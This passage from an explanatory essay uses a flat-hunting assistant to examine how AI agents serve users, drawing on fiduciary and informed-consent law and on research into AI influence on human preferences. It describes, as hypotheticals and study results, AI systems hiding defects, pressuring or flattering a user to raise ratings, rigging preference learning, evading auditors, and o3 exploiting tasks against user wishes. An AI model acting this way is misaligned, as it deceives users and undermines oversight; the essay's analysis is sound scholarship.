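High agreement doesn't always mean that a model can predict how individuals differ. If 70% of people would answer "yes", a model that answers "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, tested whether language models given personal information about someone could capture these differences. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more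 accurate than the same language model without the personal information.

Stronger models may well do better than these. But part of the gap comes from the people, who gave a different answer to nearly one question in five when asked again. On those questions, it isn't clear which answer a perfect twin should give. Also, the surveys and experiments in the tests weren't designed to fool the twins. An assistant that searches a million plans for a high rating would find the twins' errors much more often.

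### A predicted "yes"

Suppose the model improves until it is never wrong. It predicts that the woman would accept the flat at £1,560, so the assistant signs the lease without asking her. She would have said yes, but she still has a complaint, as Sun's patient did when the surgeon correctly guessed that he would love his new nose.

Doctors turn to substituted judgment because the patient can't answer, but the woman can answer a text message. If the assistant asks her, she can also ask a question of her own, refuse for no reason, or agree to this flat on a condition nobody had thought of. Her answer decides whether the assistant may sign. A prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided, and a letting agent couldn't hold her to a lease by proving that she would have signed it.

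People do act on predicted consent in small matters. A neighbour who sees your parcel in the rain will take it indoors without ringing you at work, and you would find it odd if she rang, because the stakes are low and you can have the parcel back whenever you like. The woman could also tell the assistant to book any viewing it thinks she would want. The assistant would then be using its predictions to act on permission she had already given.

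A year's lease is different because it costs thousands of pounds and is hard to undo. Informed consent would also require her to understand what she was agreeing to, and the model's knowledge of the lease doesn't give her that understanding.

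## Following the duties of a fiduciary

If the woman had hired a human agent to find her flat, the agent would be a *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another's interest, as trustees and lawyers must. The agent would owe her this duty however pleased she was with the result. Several legal scholars and AI researchers want to hold AI systems, or the companies that run them, to similar duties. Her approval would then no longer be a target. If the agent got a 9 for plan C by not telling her about the damp, the rating would only measure how well the omission had worked.

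An agent can also break these duties without harming anyone. Suppose a landlord secretly pays the agent £200 to recommend the sound flat in plan B. It is still the best flat, and she would rate it the same before and after moving in, so the payment wouldn't change any of the four proxies. But Deborah DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show any harm.

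Sitkoff (2013) argues that narrowing an agent's discretion isn't enough to protect the principal, because instructions can rarely cover every circumstance. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for fiduciary duties. Some scholars argue that the duties protect people who have given someone else power over them, as patients do with doctors. Others see the duties as a way for courts to complete a contract, using the terms both sides would have chosen if they could have negotiated everything.

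### Loyalty, care, candour and obedience

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law with no force of its own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's main duties are:

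- *Loyalty* (sections 8.01 to 8.05). The agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. It may not take payments from third parties, represent the other side, compete with the principal, or use her property or secrets for anyone else.
- *Care* (8.08). The agent must show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skill has to live up to the claim.
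- *Candour* (8.11). The agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to the job, unless it owes someone else a stronger duty of secrecy or the principal doesn't want to know.
- *Obedience* (8.09). The agent must stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions.

The principal and agent can agree to raise or lower the standard of care, but they can't keep the relationship and drop loyalty altogether. As DeMott explains, if a contract has one party act for another and under the other's control, a clause disclaiming all fiduciary duties has no effect.

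The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, so the woman's assistant can't be an agent in the legal sense. People who want fiduciary AI therefore either borrow these rules as a design standard or apply them to the company behind the assistant. The rules are American, but DeMott notes that agency law may vary less between common-law countries than other areas of law do.

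### Authority when the agent acts

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words state or imply, and to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when it decides how to act. In Open Casebook's example, a mechanic asked to repair some brakes doesn't need separate permission to turn a socket counterclockwise, but can hardly take the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

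In the flat search, the woman's objective is a decent home, so the assistant may write to letting agents, book viewings and tell her about a sound flat at £1,560. It may not sign a lease for that flat, because she set a cap of £1,500 and has said nothing to suggest she would waive it. Signing the lease is plan B, the only plan that failed the literal test. The assistant can use her objective to decide what to look for and report, but it can't commit her to anything her instructions rule out.

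An agent also can't rely on a reading that it knows the principal didn't intend. Under section 2.01, it has to reasonably believe that the principal wants it to act as it does. The language model that read "some" as one object had recognized that the user wanted more than one, so a human agent in its position could not defend that choice by pointing to the wording.

Plan E fails because of the timing. Even if the woman once asked for a flat near her office, section 3.09 ends an agent's authority when circumstances should lead it to conclude that she would no longer agree. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute, so the agent has to interpret instructions according to her present wishes. The principal can also change her instructions at any time, even if that breaks a contract with the agent. Parfit's young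 nobleman couldn't have used an ordinary agent to bind his older self, because the older man could dismiss the agent.

Incidental authority can bind a principal to terms she has never seen. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which the court decided that homeowners had accepted terms displayed on packages of shingles because their roofers opened them. An assistant that searches twenty property websites could likewise click "I agree" on each one.

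### Consent before a conflict

Suppose a letting company pays the assistant's provider £200 for every tenant it sends. For a human agent this would breach the duty of loyalty unless the principal consented. Under section 8.06, her consent counts only if the agent

- acts in good faith and deals fairly with her,
- discloses all material facts that it knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect her judgment, and
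- asks about a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the job.

She can waive the disclosure by saying she already knows the facts or doesn't want them. But a general clause allowing the provider to "pursue its commercial interests" would not be enough. DeMott compares her consent to consent to an act that would otherwise be an intentional wrong, which requires the person to be willing for that particular act to happen.

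These conditions deal with the weakness of approval on first sight. For a fiduciary, a "yes" obtained by concealing the £200 doesn't count as approval. The words "should know" mean that an assistant can't excuse itself by leaving the surveyor's report unopened.

The duty of candour covers the damp itself, since a damp wall isn't a conflict of interest. Christiano's informed judge would get much the same disclosure. But an approval-directed agent would still search for the highest rating, with the dangers Turner described, while a fiduciary who has valid consent gains nothing from a higher rating.

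### Approval after the act

An agent who acts without authority may hope that the principal will ratify the act, which would give it the same effect as if she had authorized it beforehand. Under section 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind her if she didn't know the material facts, unless she knew that she lacked them.

In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) applied this rule to Click Media, a marketing company whose contractor had sent illegal text messages to find customers for payday lenders. The man who sued argued that Click Media had ratified the messages by accepting the benefits without investigating. Click Media's contract allowed text marketing but required it to be lawful. The court found no evidence that Click Media knew the messages were illegal, or knew anything that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, so it held that the company hadn't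 ratified them.

Ikuta also repeats an example from the Restatement. A principal who knows that a chandelier came from an old building, and approves its purchase without inspecting it, takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events.

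Suppose the assistant were a human agent who signed the lease on the damp flat without asking the woman. She sees some flattering photographs and replies, "Lovely, thank you." If the agent hid the damp, her reply doesn't ratify the lease. But if the photographs showed a large brown stain and she approved without asking about it, she may have taken the risk, as with the chandelier.

A principal may also approve an act only because undoing it would cost more. DeMott observes in *Ratification* that it would be unfair to treat such approval as forgiving the agent, and that the law tends to reduce its effect on the principal's claims against the agent. The woman who stayed because moving would cost too much could therefore be bound to her landlord and still have a complaint against her agent. Hindsight endorsement misses this distinction because it records only that she would rather stay.

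Plan D is harder, because after six months she may know all the material facts, and then the ratification rule doesn't protect her. If the agent sent the messages to improve its own rating, it acted for its own benefit and broke the duty of loyalty. But if it sincerely thought she would be happier liking the flat than leaving it, disloyalty is much harder to establish.

### What counts as informed consent

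Medicine has related rules for treatment. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp discuss five elements of informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and consent. They distinguish consent that satisfies an institution's rules from what they call autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to act, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. A patient who signs a form without understanding it may have satisfied the institution's rules without giving autonomous authorization.

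In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court considered how much a doctor must disclose. A surgeon hadn't told a young man that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would likely consider it significant when deciding. It rejected medical custom as the standard for what doctors must tell patients.

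The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), but extended it to risks that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her this, partly because the doctor expected women who heard about the risk to ask for a caesarean, which was good evidence that patients cared about it.

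Montgomery's addition would require a lot of an AI assistant, because the assistant would have to tell the user more as it learned more about her. Most tenants might not care that a spare room has no window, but the woman's assistant may know from her messages that she paints at home. It would then have to tell her the room has none.

To win, a patient has to show that disclosure would have changed their decision. The *Canterbury* court also worried that hindsight and bitterness would colour an injured patient's own testimony on this, so it asked instead what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if given the facts.

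Here is how the five plans fare under the two sets of rules.

| Plan | An agent's duties | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| A: two hours from work | Careless if the assistant ignored the journey | Valid if she understands the journey |
| B: sound flat, £60 over the cap | Permitted, because she decides about the cap | Valid if she understands the rent and her other options |
| C: damp left out | Breach of candour | Invalid, because the damp is material |
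| D: damp left out, then messages | Breach of candour at the start, and of loyalty if the messages serve the assistant | Her original "yes" was invalid, and later contentment doesn't repair it |
| E: beside her old job | Careless if the assistant didn't check where she works | Doubtful if she thinks it searched near her new job |

Unlike the four proxies, these rules don't rank plans. They exclude plan C but may permit both A and B, so the assistant still needs another way to choose among the permitted plans.

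### From human agents to AI

The early proposals concentrated on conflicts of interest. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes such conflicts, makes the rest transparent and puts users' interests first. They discuss ways to encourage this, from market pressure to strong regulation. A loyal assistant might attract customers, but only if they could distinguish it from a disloyal one. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that users may not suspect a conflict. Kolt thinks an overarching duty of loyalty would also spare them from writing long, burdensome instructions, but warns that adapting common-law duties to AI is difficult.

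Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into a procedure for designers and auditors, who establish the context, identify the principals, assess their best interests and, if there are several principals, combine those interests. They then check the system for loyalty and care. The order matters because engineers have to know whom the system serves before they choose what it optimizes. For example, a medical AI might have a duty to serve its patients' best interests but only to obey the technicians who operate it.

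John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposes teaching AI systems legal standards. A standard such as "act loyally" is vague, but courts have applied it to many situations, and their written opinions show how. Nay later tested whether language models could judge if conduct described in American court opinions met fiduciary standards. OpenAI's newest model at the time was right 78% of the time, against 27% for a model from 2020. This suggests that models can learn what loyalty requires, but not that they will act loyally. In METR's tests, o3 used exploits even though it could tell that they went against the user's wishes.

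The most developed recent proposal is about companies, not their models. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who use an assistant over a long period. Developers control the assistant's behaviour, persona and memory, and users can't check whether it is working in their interests. Lange doesn't think this control is enough by itself, since employers have a lot of control over employees and aren't their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and Lange argues that it does this by building a system that expresses concern for users and invites them to rely on it.

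According to Lange, the strength of this undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much it encourages users to disclose, and how long it keeps them engaged. A general-purpose assistant with months of someone's personal history would usually meet the threshold. A companion app would owe more care and candour than a productivity tool, but both would have the same four duties.

American courts may not agree. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), in which customers named a price for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and kept the difference without telling them. The court held that Priceline wasn't their agent, because customers had no control over the booking once they had bid, and the transaction was nearly instantaneous. The woman can redirect her assistant all week, so her case looks stronger. But if an assistant completed the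 whole job in two seconds, its provider could try Priceline's argument.

Some legislation goes further. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires certain intermediaries that manage people's data rights to act in those people's best interests. That duty applies only to intermediaries, so the act wouldn't by itself make the woman's flat-hunting assistant a fiduciary. In the United States, the Data Care Act of 2021 and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have imposed duties of loyalty or care on many online services, but Congress passed neither.

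### Measuring someone's best interests

An agent must mainly follow its principal's wishes, but some other fiduciaries must decide what is good for the person they serve. Benthall and Shekman adopt this best-interests model for AI because users often can't understand a system well enough to instruct it. In one of their examples, an email provider keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

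This brings back the need for a proxy. Benthall and Shekman consider learning people's interests from their behaviour, stated preferences or measured well-being, and admit that each source can mislead. The result would be a reward function r, which the system would use to estimate the value of a situation s:

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + β · E[V(s′)] )

Here a is an action, s′ is the situation that follows, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose the damp flat is worth 100 points more to the woman today, but she will lose 150 points in a year. If β is 0.95 a month, the later loss counts as 150 × 0.95¹² ≈ 81, and the damp flat is in her best interests. If β is 0.99, the loss counts as 133, and the flat is not. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might properly use a higher β than the user's own, but the assistant would then be deciding how much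 she ought to care about the future.

Defenders of fiduciary AI can answer that the duty of care also covers the choice of proxy, so an AI could still use a proxy, but someone would have to justify it. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company sued because its service is addictive and harmful. The company argues in good faith that it took engagement as a sign of what users wanted. A court could adopt a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being, and find the company negligent for relying on engagement.

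They also point to narrower duties, such as a ban on secret commissions, that don't require anyone to estimate a person's welfare. Trust law has gone further with the prudent investor rule, which largely equates beneficiaries' interests with sound investment by the standards of modern finance. This makes the trustee's conduct easier to judge, but a beneficiary who wants to avoid certain companies for political reasons may not get her way. A "prudent tenant rule" could similarly protect the woman from damp but ignore her need for a room to paint in.

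### Companies with several parties to serve

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, loyalty to users would threaten its main source of income. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would distract from reforms to the companies' business models and market power.

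Benthall and Shekman reply that directors have to obey the law while serving shareholders. A legal duty to users would limit how the company could make money, as other laws do, and penalties for breaking it would hurt shareholders too. How well this works depends partly on the size of the penalties. If a company gains g from a breach and has a probability p of getting caught, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when

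p · F > g

where F is everything it would then have to pay. Suppose a provider earns £2 million in secret commissions and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed £20 million. If a court only made it hand back the commissions, the scheme would still earn £1.8 million on average.

Lange applies the same concern to training. If a developer uses engagement, retention or satisfaction scores to shape an assistant that people depend on, the developer's duty of loyalty may conflict with its commercial interest even before anyone is harmed. Lange's remedy, taken from fiduciary law, is to eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop the activity. Dropping retention from the training reward would be one way to eliminate the conflict.

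Companies can also use contracts to limit their fiduciary duties. DeMott describes a collector who sent his coins to an auction house and said he had told it not to involve a certain expert, whom he detested. The house consulted the expert anyway. It won in court because the contract gave it "complete discretion" over consulting experts, which put the decision outside its duties as his agent. An AI provider could try to reserve the same discretion over which flats to show first. Lawmakers could forbid such clauses, but without a ban, judges might uphold them.

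Even a provider with no advertisers may serve people whose interests conflict, such as 500 users who want the same flat. Trust law's *duty of impartiality* allows a fiduciary to treat beneficiaries unequally as long as self-interest and favouritism don't affect the choice. That would stop the provider from favouring whoever paid it a bonus, but it doesn't determine which of the 500 should hear about the flat first.

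### An agent that can't be sued

A human agent who hides a damp wall may have to pay damages or lose a licence, and usually knows it. The assistant has no money or career to lose. Its provider does, which is a good reason to put the duties on the provider, but the provider then has to get the assistant to comply. If it does this through training, it needs a way to score compliance, and the assistant may learn to score well instead of complying.

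Suppose the provider counts the omissions its auditors find. One assistant carelessly leaves out 2 defects per 100 flats, and auditors catch a fifth of these, or 0.4 on average. Another hides 10 per 100 flats so skilfully that auditors catch only a fiftieth, or 0.2 on average. The second assistant has the better record, so training on that record would favour it.

Duties still have an advantage over approval here, because whether the assistant mentioned the damp is a question of fact. A provider can keep a record of every document the assistant opened and every message it sent, and few human agents leave such a good record. An auditor who finds the surveyor's report in the record, and no mention of damp in the messages, can establish the breach without asking whether the woman likes her flat. The record helps less when the assistant worked out for itself that the flat was damp, for example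 from the age of the roof and the angle of a photograph. The auditor would then need to know what the assistant had concluded, which is the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu tried to solve with their reporter.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

Much of this depends on informing the principal, but people often don't take in what they are told. Benthall and Shekman note that most users never read the contracts they accept online. They add that a system trained to get clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in ways that produce uninformed consent, even if nobody designed it to. People can also miss problems in what they do read, as participants did with the flawed recommendations in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

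The court in *Montgomery* anticipated part of this problem when it held that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty to inform by bombarding a patient with technical detail she can't reasonably be expected to grasp. An assistant could do better than a printed contract by putting "this flat is damp, and the last tenant complained about mould" at the top of a message, answering questions at any hour, and asking the woman to explain in her own words what she is agreeing to. But it would have to limit this to the few facts that matter most to her, because she won't read forty warnings any more carefully than she reads a contract.

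Benthall and Shekman therefore hold that consent alone doesn't fulfill a fiduciary's duty to its principals, and that loyalty has to govern the design of the choices people see. For secret commissions, the simplest design is not to take them, which protects the woman even if she never reads about them.

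## Why an AI can gain by changing the person who judges it

Even an assistant that takes no commissions can gain at the woman's expense if its score depends on her answers. It can raise the score by finding her a better flat, or by changing her so that she rates a worse flat more highly. Some objectives reward it for changing her, and it is often hard to tell which ones.

### Three ways to get the same "yes"

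Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever she accepts a flat. As before, the damp flat saves her £110 a month, but a dry home is worth £250 a month to her. She accepts the damp flat if

110 − d · q + c > 0

Here, d is how much she minds damp, in pounds a month, q is how likely she thinks it is that the flat is damp, and c is what refusing would cost her. If she knows about the damp and can refuse freely, the total is −140 and she refuses. The assistant can get a "yes" by changing any of the three numbers.

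| What changes | What the assistant does | d | q | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Describes the flat honestly | 250 | 1 | 0 | −140 |
| Her preferences | Praises old, cool houses until she minds damp less | 100 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Her beliefs | Sends photographs from a dry summer | 250 | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Her cost of refusing | Lets the other flats go, so that refusing means £1,800 in hotel bills, or £150 a month over a year | 250 | 1 | 150 | 10 |

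The assistant earns the same point each time, and it would earn no more for a flat she loved. Someone reading a record of her answers couldn't tell what the assistant had done.

As with her later endorsement, giving her the facts would undo only the change in her beliefs. Under pressure she may understand everything, dislike the flat as much as ever, and still take it. Pressure can come from urgency, if the assistant holds back a listing until Thursday and the agent wants an answer by Friday. That deadline is real, whereas an invented one would also mislead her. Pressure can also come from dependence, if the assistant has all her paperwork and she would lose weeks by starting again without it.

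Pressure is less useful if the score is a rating, because she could take the damp flat and still give it a 1. The assistant would then have to penalize low ratings too, for example by working more slowly after each one.

### Putting the judge inside the model

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent an AI that changes what someone wants.

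Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward the person would give, in state of mind θ, when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in state of mind θ, leads to both the new state of the world s′ and the new state of mind θ′. One message from the assistant can therefore change both which flat the woman rents and how she will rate it.

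To score a policy, someone now has to decide which of the person's states of mind to use when rating each step. In some settings the choice doesn't matter, because the same policy is best under every reward function the person could have. Carroll and colleagues call the other settings "normatively ambiguous".

Under their definition, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways θ could develop, compared with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximizes it influences the person.

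Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, this definition covers both the praise for old houses and the misleading photographs. But it can miss pressure. When the assistant lets the other flats go, it changes S, the state of the world. Unless this also frightens her or changes her mind, θ develops as it would have anyway, and by this definition the assistant hasn't influenced her.

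### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first, Bob wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. One exposure converts him, and he then wants to see them always. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original state of mind.

The original Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. The converted Bob rates being shown one at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the Bob who lives through each step scores it, the first exposure gets −100 and each later one gets 100.

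| Steps | Total if the AI always shows them | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Converting Bob gives the AI a net gain from the third step on. If Bob objected more strongly, the gain would only come later. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, it would begin at the thirteenth step.

Someone might argue that, if these numbers are right, the AI should convert Bob because he will be content almost the whole time. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds up ratings from two states of mind as if they shared a scale, and philosophers dispute whether that makes sense. Each Bob would also have a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could overstate his objection to outweigh the converted Bob's approval, the converted Bob could overstate his enthusiasm in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

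A second example has the same ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does, she is full of energy and glad it nudged her. Many people who would leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no formula that uses only the ratings can give the right answer in both cases.

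### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's case is an example of a wider pattern. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple settings with two states of mind, where the result of every action is certain and nobody can undo the influence. Suppose the person scores each step according to their state of mind at that time, and the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after influencing them than it could without doing so. Then every optimal policy includes the influence once the AI plans far enough ahead.

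The proof works because the AI takes a loss once, when it influences the person, and gains at every step afterwards, so even a small gain eventually makes up for the loss. If the assistant loses 50 rating points by changing the woman's mind and then gains half a point a day, it makes up the loss after 100 days. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

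Scoring each step by the person's current state of mind can even favour influence that the person never wants. In another example, someone initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence raises these ratings to 25 and 20, so they prefer inaction by five points both before and after. Yet over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An assistant could have the same incentive to flatter a user if flattery made her give higher ratings, even though she would always rather it stopped.

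### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Designers who want to protect Bob could score the AI by other preferences than his current ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards changing them into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it leaves even more room for influence |
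| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or change the person in order to satisfy them |
| Natural-shift reward | Those they would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing | Can still reward influence, and gives up on helping them improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows little except inaction |
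| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no weight on later steps | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every set they could have, all of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

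Several of these resemble proxies from the flat search. Hindsight endorsement is close to final reward. A model of the woman that nobody updates after Monday gives an initial reward, and extrapolated volition gives a privileged one. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and to myopic reward, because training often treats each answer separately. They note that all such comparisons simplify.

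An AI that maximizes final reward converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because after one exposure he would rate that step at 100, but would have rated being left alone at only 10.

Under initial reward, what the AI does to Bob depends on when it learns his preferences. It leaves him alone if it learns them before his conversion, but if it learns them afterwards, it keeps him converted and converts him again if he recovers by chance. This happens even though the AI can't change the preferences that score it, which makes initial reward look safer because the AI seems to have no reason to change the person. Learning Bob's preferences again every month might not help, since the converted Bob would give the same answers.

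Initial reward can also favour changing someone's preferences. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until an AI motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. But the best policy by his original ambition is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him. The AI changes his preferences because he can't become a poet without coming to hate it, and it gains nothing from the hatred itself.

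In a more contrived example, the AI changes the person as a means of raising his score. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but his score by his new preferences is −5, because he is anxious and still drinks less than he aims for.

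Real-time reward would leave Derek alone but convert Bob, and natural-shift reward would do the opposite. Apart from privileged reward, which depends on the designer's choice, only the constrained and Pareto-efficient objectives leave both men alone. They do so by having the AI do nothing, which also leaves Diana on her couch.

The Pareto-efficient objective allows some influence. The AI first rules out any policy that scores worse than inaction by even one set of preferences the person could come to have. From the rest, it picks a policy that no other can improve on by some of those preferences without doing worse by others. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, whether still undecided or already persuaded to become a cook or a teacher. The objective therefore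 allows the AI to persuade Taylor either way, but doesn't determine which career it should choose.

### Planning less far ahead, or further

An AI that planned only two steps ahead would never convert Bob, so limiting how far ahead it plans looks like a simple solution. This can help because some influence takes many steps to carry out, and a short horizon may end before the AI gains more reward from the influence than it gave up to exert it.

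But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later drawbacks of influencing people. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the headline every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also warn that a longer horizon could let a recommender learn to addict its users, which takes more steps than a single misleading headline.

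The same influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, the AI gets a reward of 1 per step if it leaves the person alone. If it influences the person, its reward is -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative.

| Steps planned | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
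| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who found it at ten steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen. However, a real system has many possible kinds of influence, each optimal over a different range of horizons, so a change that removes one may introduce another.

It may be unclear how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service always recommends the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but the prediction depends on everything the user will watch afterwards. The company then retrains the predictor on what users did. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle of recommending and retraining can lead to the same policy as planning for the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate enough.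 In practice, prediction errors and changing audiences weaken the effect. An assistant trained on single replies could come to optimize for long-term results in the same way if each reply were scored by the chance that the user would renew her subscription.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far the preferences in each objective were known, but an assistant that has to learn them while it works can also gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who wants to be a banker can get a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can get only 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximizes reward asks the mother.

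Learning is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. The child's learning is riggable because the choice of parent decides the answer. In uninfluenceable learning, described earlier, facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent can only discover it. If both parents were certain to agree, the child would find out what they thought by asking either one.

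Rigging can be attractive even when it guarantees a loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 available from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored a point higher if both choices were judged by the same career, whichever career that was.

An agent may also gain by never asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money at the top and a stethoscope at the bottom. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". Until the agent asked, its score weighted the two careers equally, so it went straight to the money and scored 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the standard its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. The woman's assistant could do something similar by never asking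 whether she minds damp, or by asking on the day her credit card bill arrives.

Preventing the agent from changing the average isn't enough. Suppose a chess program's goal is for its own side to win, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to the other side winning. A white win and a black win are each still 50% likely to be its goal, so the learning isn't riggable. But the program gains by switching, since it is much easier to lose at chess than to win.

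Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write on a note and seal in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge the note. Under their proposal, its goal would instead be the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Forging the note then doesn't help, because a forged note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

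This requires the designers to work out a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Herd's and Shah's designs rely on people being able to correct the AI as it works. The woman would also want to tell her assistant on Wednesday that it had misunderstood her on Monday, and an assistant that has to accept her corrections has a reason to influence what she says.

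### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They consider the Pareto-efficient objective too conservative, and would let an AI try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it changes them. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they represent beliefs separately from preferences, so they can set different limits for each.

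For preferences, they compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences expected at time t under the two policies, the AI must satisfy

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and keep each Δ(t) at or below a limit δ. Suppose the messages in plan D raise the woman's liking for her damp flat by 0.3 points a week, and without them it would stay the same. If δ is 2, the messages have to stop after six weeks. If B is 30 over 26 weeks, they have to stop after four, because a lasting change counts again every week. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline at any time.

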